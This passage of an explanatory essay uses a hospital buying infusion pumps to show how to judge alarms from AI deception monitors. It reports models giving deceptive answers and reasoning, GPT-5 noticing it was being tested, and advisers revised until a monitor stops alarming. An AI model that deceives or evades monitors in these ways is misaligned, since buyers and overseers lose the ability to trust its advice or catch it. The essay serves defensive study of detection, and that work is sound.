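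Smith and colleagues examined five ways around these problems:

- Look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its purpose. This still requires knowing what it believes.
- Take the labels from the model's written reasoning. This counts every deception that the model doesn't write about as honest.
- Train a known belief into the model. Researchers must then check that the training worked, which is the original problem again.
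- Study deception in real use. Actions give better evidence than words, but there are more possible explanations for them.
- Train on simple lies and hope that the detector also works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody can confirm this without examples of strategic ones.

They don't consider the problem hopeless, but they say people need evidence that a detector works before they take disruptive steps in response to it, such as pausing the use of a system.

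A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts the warnings but is more optimistic about the first workaround. The commenter argues that for many factual statements, researchers can measure whether a model believes them, and that catching statements it believes false is valuable in itself. This seems a reasonable target for the hospital when checking claims such as a failure rate, though it leaves out misdirection. Another commenter questions whether a language model has a real self behind the role, and argues that the important question is whether the model would drop the role if the stakes became real, as an ethical human actor would. The buyer's pumps are real, so a supplier could hardly excuse a false failure rate by saying that its adviser was playing a role.

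*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows how uncertain the labels for lies can be. The researchers collected about 200,000 answers in 12 settings and first labelled them by rules, such as whether a model had changed its answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Some models had apparently changed their answers by chance rather than to please the user.

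Even a few wrong labels in the test data can greatly distort estimates of a monitor's accuracy. Suppose a monitor flags 5 of 100 supposedly honest test cases, but 4 of those 5 were really deceptive. Its measured false alarm rate is 5%, but its real rate is about 1%. At a base rate of 1%, the hospital would think 15% of its alarms were right when the true figure was 48%. If honest cases that the monitor flagged were mislabeled as deceptive, a poor monitor would look good.

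### From the test to the hospital

A good result on one kind of lie may not carry over to another. Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half their types of lie. The AUROC was 0.95 on those types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest, barely better than asking an untrained model. In the contest that EleutherAI entered, a language model acting as judge averaged 0.96 on one set of conversations and about 0.56 on another.

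The AUROC also does not measure how well the monitor's threshold works. On the easier set, that judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.82. A monitor with that balanced accuracy might detect 82% of deceptive cases and falsely flag 18% of honest ones. At a base rate of 1%, only about 4% of its alarms would then be correct.

Tests often contain far more deception than ordinary use does. Half of the cases in Hopkins and colleagues' detector tests were lies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an earlier model, o3, gave deceptive answers in 47% of tests with obstructed coding tasks and 87% of tests that asked it to describe a missing image. By contrast, AEI, an American think tank, reports that when OpenAI monitored the models' chains of thought, it found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of its successor's. AEI also reports that 81% of the monitor's alarms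 were correct. If that figure was measured at a base rate of 4.8%, about 46% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct at a base rate of 1%.

Serious misbehaviour may be much rarer still. OpenAI replayed internal coding work with its later model GPT-5.5 and found misbehaviour at the second-highest of its severity levels in 0.01% of cases, and none at the highest. At that base rate, if a monitor had a 90% detection rate and 5% false alarms, only about one in 560 alarms would be correct. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor used to estimate it could have missed some cases. It recognised 97.6% of known cases at this severity level, but when OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, it gave fewer than half of them that rating. A high detection rate for familiar deception is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch a new kind.

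Outsiders have to estimate base rates from indirect evidence. OpenAI used a public collection of conversations to predict how often its models misbehaved in real use, and the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. An error of that size could reverse both decisions. If the true base rate is a third of 1%, an alarm from the first monitor is right 6% of the time, too rarely to justify discarding the advice even when the loss is ten times the benefit. If the base rate is 3%, the alarm is right 36% of the time, often enough to justify discarding the advice even when the loss is only twice the benefit. The hospital should therefore repeat this calculation for a range of base rates and be wary of acting on an alarm that is worth acting on only at the top of the range.

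*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict a model's unethical behaviour before it happens, also had no base rate of its own. It used 8%, an estimate of how often users' requests are malicious, as the closest available figure. It required a monitor to catch at least 75% of cases and be right in at least 70% of its alarms. At that base rate, this would take a false alarm rate below 3%, and none of the monitors met both requirements.

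### Advisers that know someone is watching

A test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Apollo can't rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in use, but the evidence for such an effect is weak. Samples that showed awareness of testing contained less deception overall, although there was no consistent link within any one test scenario. Apollo therefore no longer treats the overall pattern as clear evidence that GPT-5 holds back when it notices a test.

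More realistic tests should reduce the problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed real conversations using a new model before its release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method based on difficult questions. The hospital could similarly ask the fifth adviser questions from past purchases, presented exactly like live enquiries. *From Hallucination to Scheming* also recommends varying both the incentive to deceive and the apparent level of oversight, since a change in the answers would suggest strategy rather than habit.

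*AI Deception* warns that countermeasures can favour more covert forms of deception, and acting on alarms can have this effect. If the hospital removes every adviser its monitor catches, any remaining deceivers will be ones the monitor can't catch, and its detection rate will fall even though the monitor hasn't changed. A supplier could speed this up by buying the same monitor and revising its adviser until the alarms stopped. The hospital can make this harder by keeping some of its checks private and changing them from time to time.

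The hospital can also measure its monitor's false alarm rate on its own material. If the monitor raises no alarms over 300 honest answers, its true false alarm rate is probably below 1%. The detection rate is harder to measure. The first monitor clears 9,415 of the 10,000 recommendations, and only 10 of those are deceptive, so staff would have to check over 900 cleared recommendations for each missed deception they found. Planting known deceptions is more practical, as long as the hospital remembers that these are staged too.

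### Responses short of dismissal

An alarm doesn't force the buyer to choose between following the advice and discarding it. There are several other responses, each with its own cost:

| Response | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Ask for evidence that the hospital can check | Staff time, plus the expense of checking |
| Consult a source with other interests | A fee, and a new set of biases to allow for |
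| Delay the purchase | Wards keep their old pumps, and an offer may expire |
| Limit the adviser to decisions that the hospital can reverse | No help from it on the largest decisions |
| Remove the adviser | Everything it knows, including what no one else will report |

Requesting evidence is often a good first step because the answer changes the odds again. Suppose the hospital asks the adviser's operator for service records signed by an independent repair firm, and that operators can supply satisfactory records 95% of the time if their adviser is honest and 20% of the time if it is deceptive. If the alarm has put the probability of deception at 15%, satisfactory records lower it to about 4%, below both of the buyer's thresholds. Failure to supply them raises it to about 74%, above both. The records must come from someone the operator doesn't control, or the operator of a deceptive adviser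 could produce them as easily as the operator of an honest one.

A speaker in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* estimates that a detailed search for deception in one record of an AI coding agent's work could cost thousands of dollars. When 15% of alarms are correct, the hospital investigates six or seven alarms for each real deception. If each investigation costs £2,000, the hospital spends about £13,000 for each deception it finds. That is worth paying to avoid a loss of £100,000, but less obviously worth paying to avoid a loss of £20,000.

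Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, use alarms in this limited way while training models. An alarm from their lie detector sends the answer to expensive, trusted reviewers instead of counting as proof of deception. The share of deception that went undetected fell from 34% with models of 1 billion parameters to 14% with models of 405 billion.

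If the only records are the supplier's own, the buyer could consult a rival manufacturer or a hospital that already owns the pump. The rival has a reason to exaggerate the pump's faults, but also to mention last December's recall, which the buyer could then confirm with the regulator.

Delay is worthwhile only if new information will arrive. Otherwise the buyer spends money and faces the same decision later. Suppose an independent laboratory will publish its test of the pump in three weeks, and each week with the old pumps costs the hospital £1,000. If the alarm has a 15% chance of being right and the possible loss is £100,000, discarding the advice immediately gives up an average of £8,500. Waiting costs £3,000, so it is better if the test will settle the matter.

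Limiting the adviser's influence reduces the possible loss, so the buyer can tolerate a higher probability of deception before it should stop listening. If the hospital can order a few pumps first and return them, deceptive advice might cost it £20,000 instead of £100,000. The threshold then rises from 9% to 33%, and the buyer can keep using an adviser even after an alarm that puts the probability of deception at 15%. Good advice on these smaller orders should not by itself restore full trust, because a patient deceiver would also give good advice on them.

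Removing an adviser by mistake does more harm than any other mistaken response, so removal makes most sense once evidence has confirmed the deception, or when the adviser's operator repeatedly refuses to support claims it could easily support.

### Accusing an honest adviser

At a base rate of 1%, the first monitor flags more than five honest recommendations for every deceptive one. An honest adviser that makes 50 recommendations a year has a 92% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, so if the hospital dismissed advisers after a single alarm, it would lose most of its honest ones within a year.

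Honest advisers won't all set off false alarms equally often either. The nursing adviser may set them off because it often disagrees with the others, or because it translates patients' complaints. Repeated alarms with the same cause add no new evidence, so the hospital shouldn't multiply the odds by 18 each time. If it removes the nursing adviser, it may lose the only warning that a pump's alarm is too quiet. Removing it would also give whoever runs the remaining advisers a reason to make them agree with the majority, which would leave the buyer with less information and make real deceivers harder to find by comparing advisers.

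False alarms can also harm people. A nurse who configured the adviser may face suspicion from colleagues, and a supplier wrongly accused of fraud may lose contracts at other hospitals or sue. The hospital can limit this harm by treating an alarm as a private question about one recommendation. It can tell the adviser's operator which claim caused the alarm and ask for an explanation, without revealing how the monitor works. If the explanation holds up, the hospital should record that it cleared the adviser, so that later readers of the file don't count the alarm against it.
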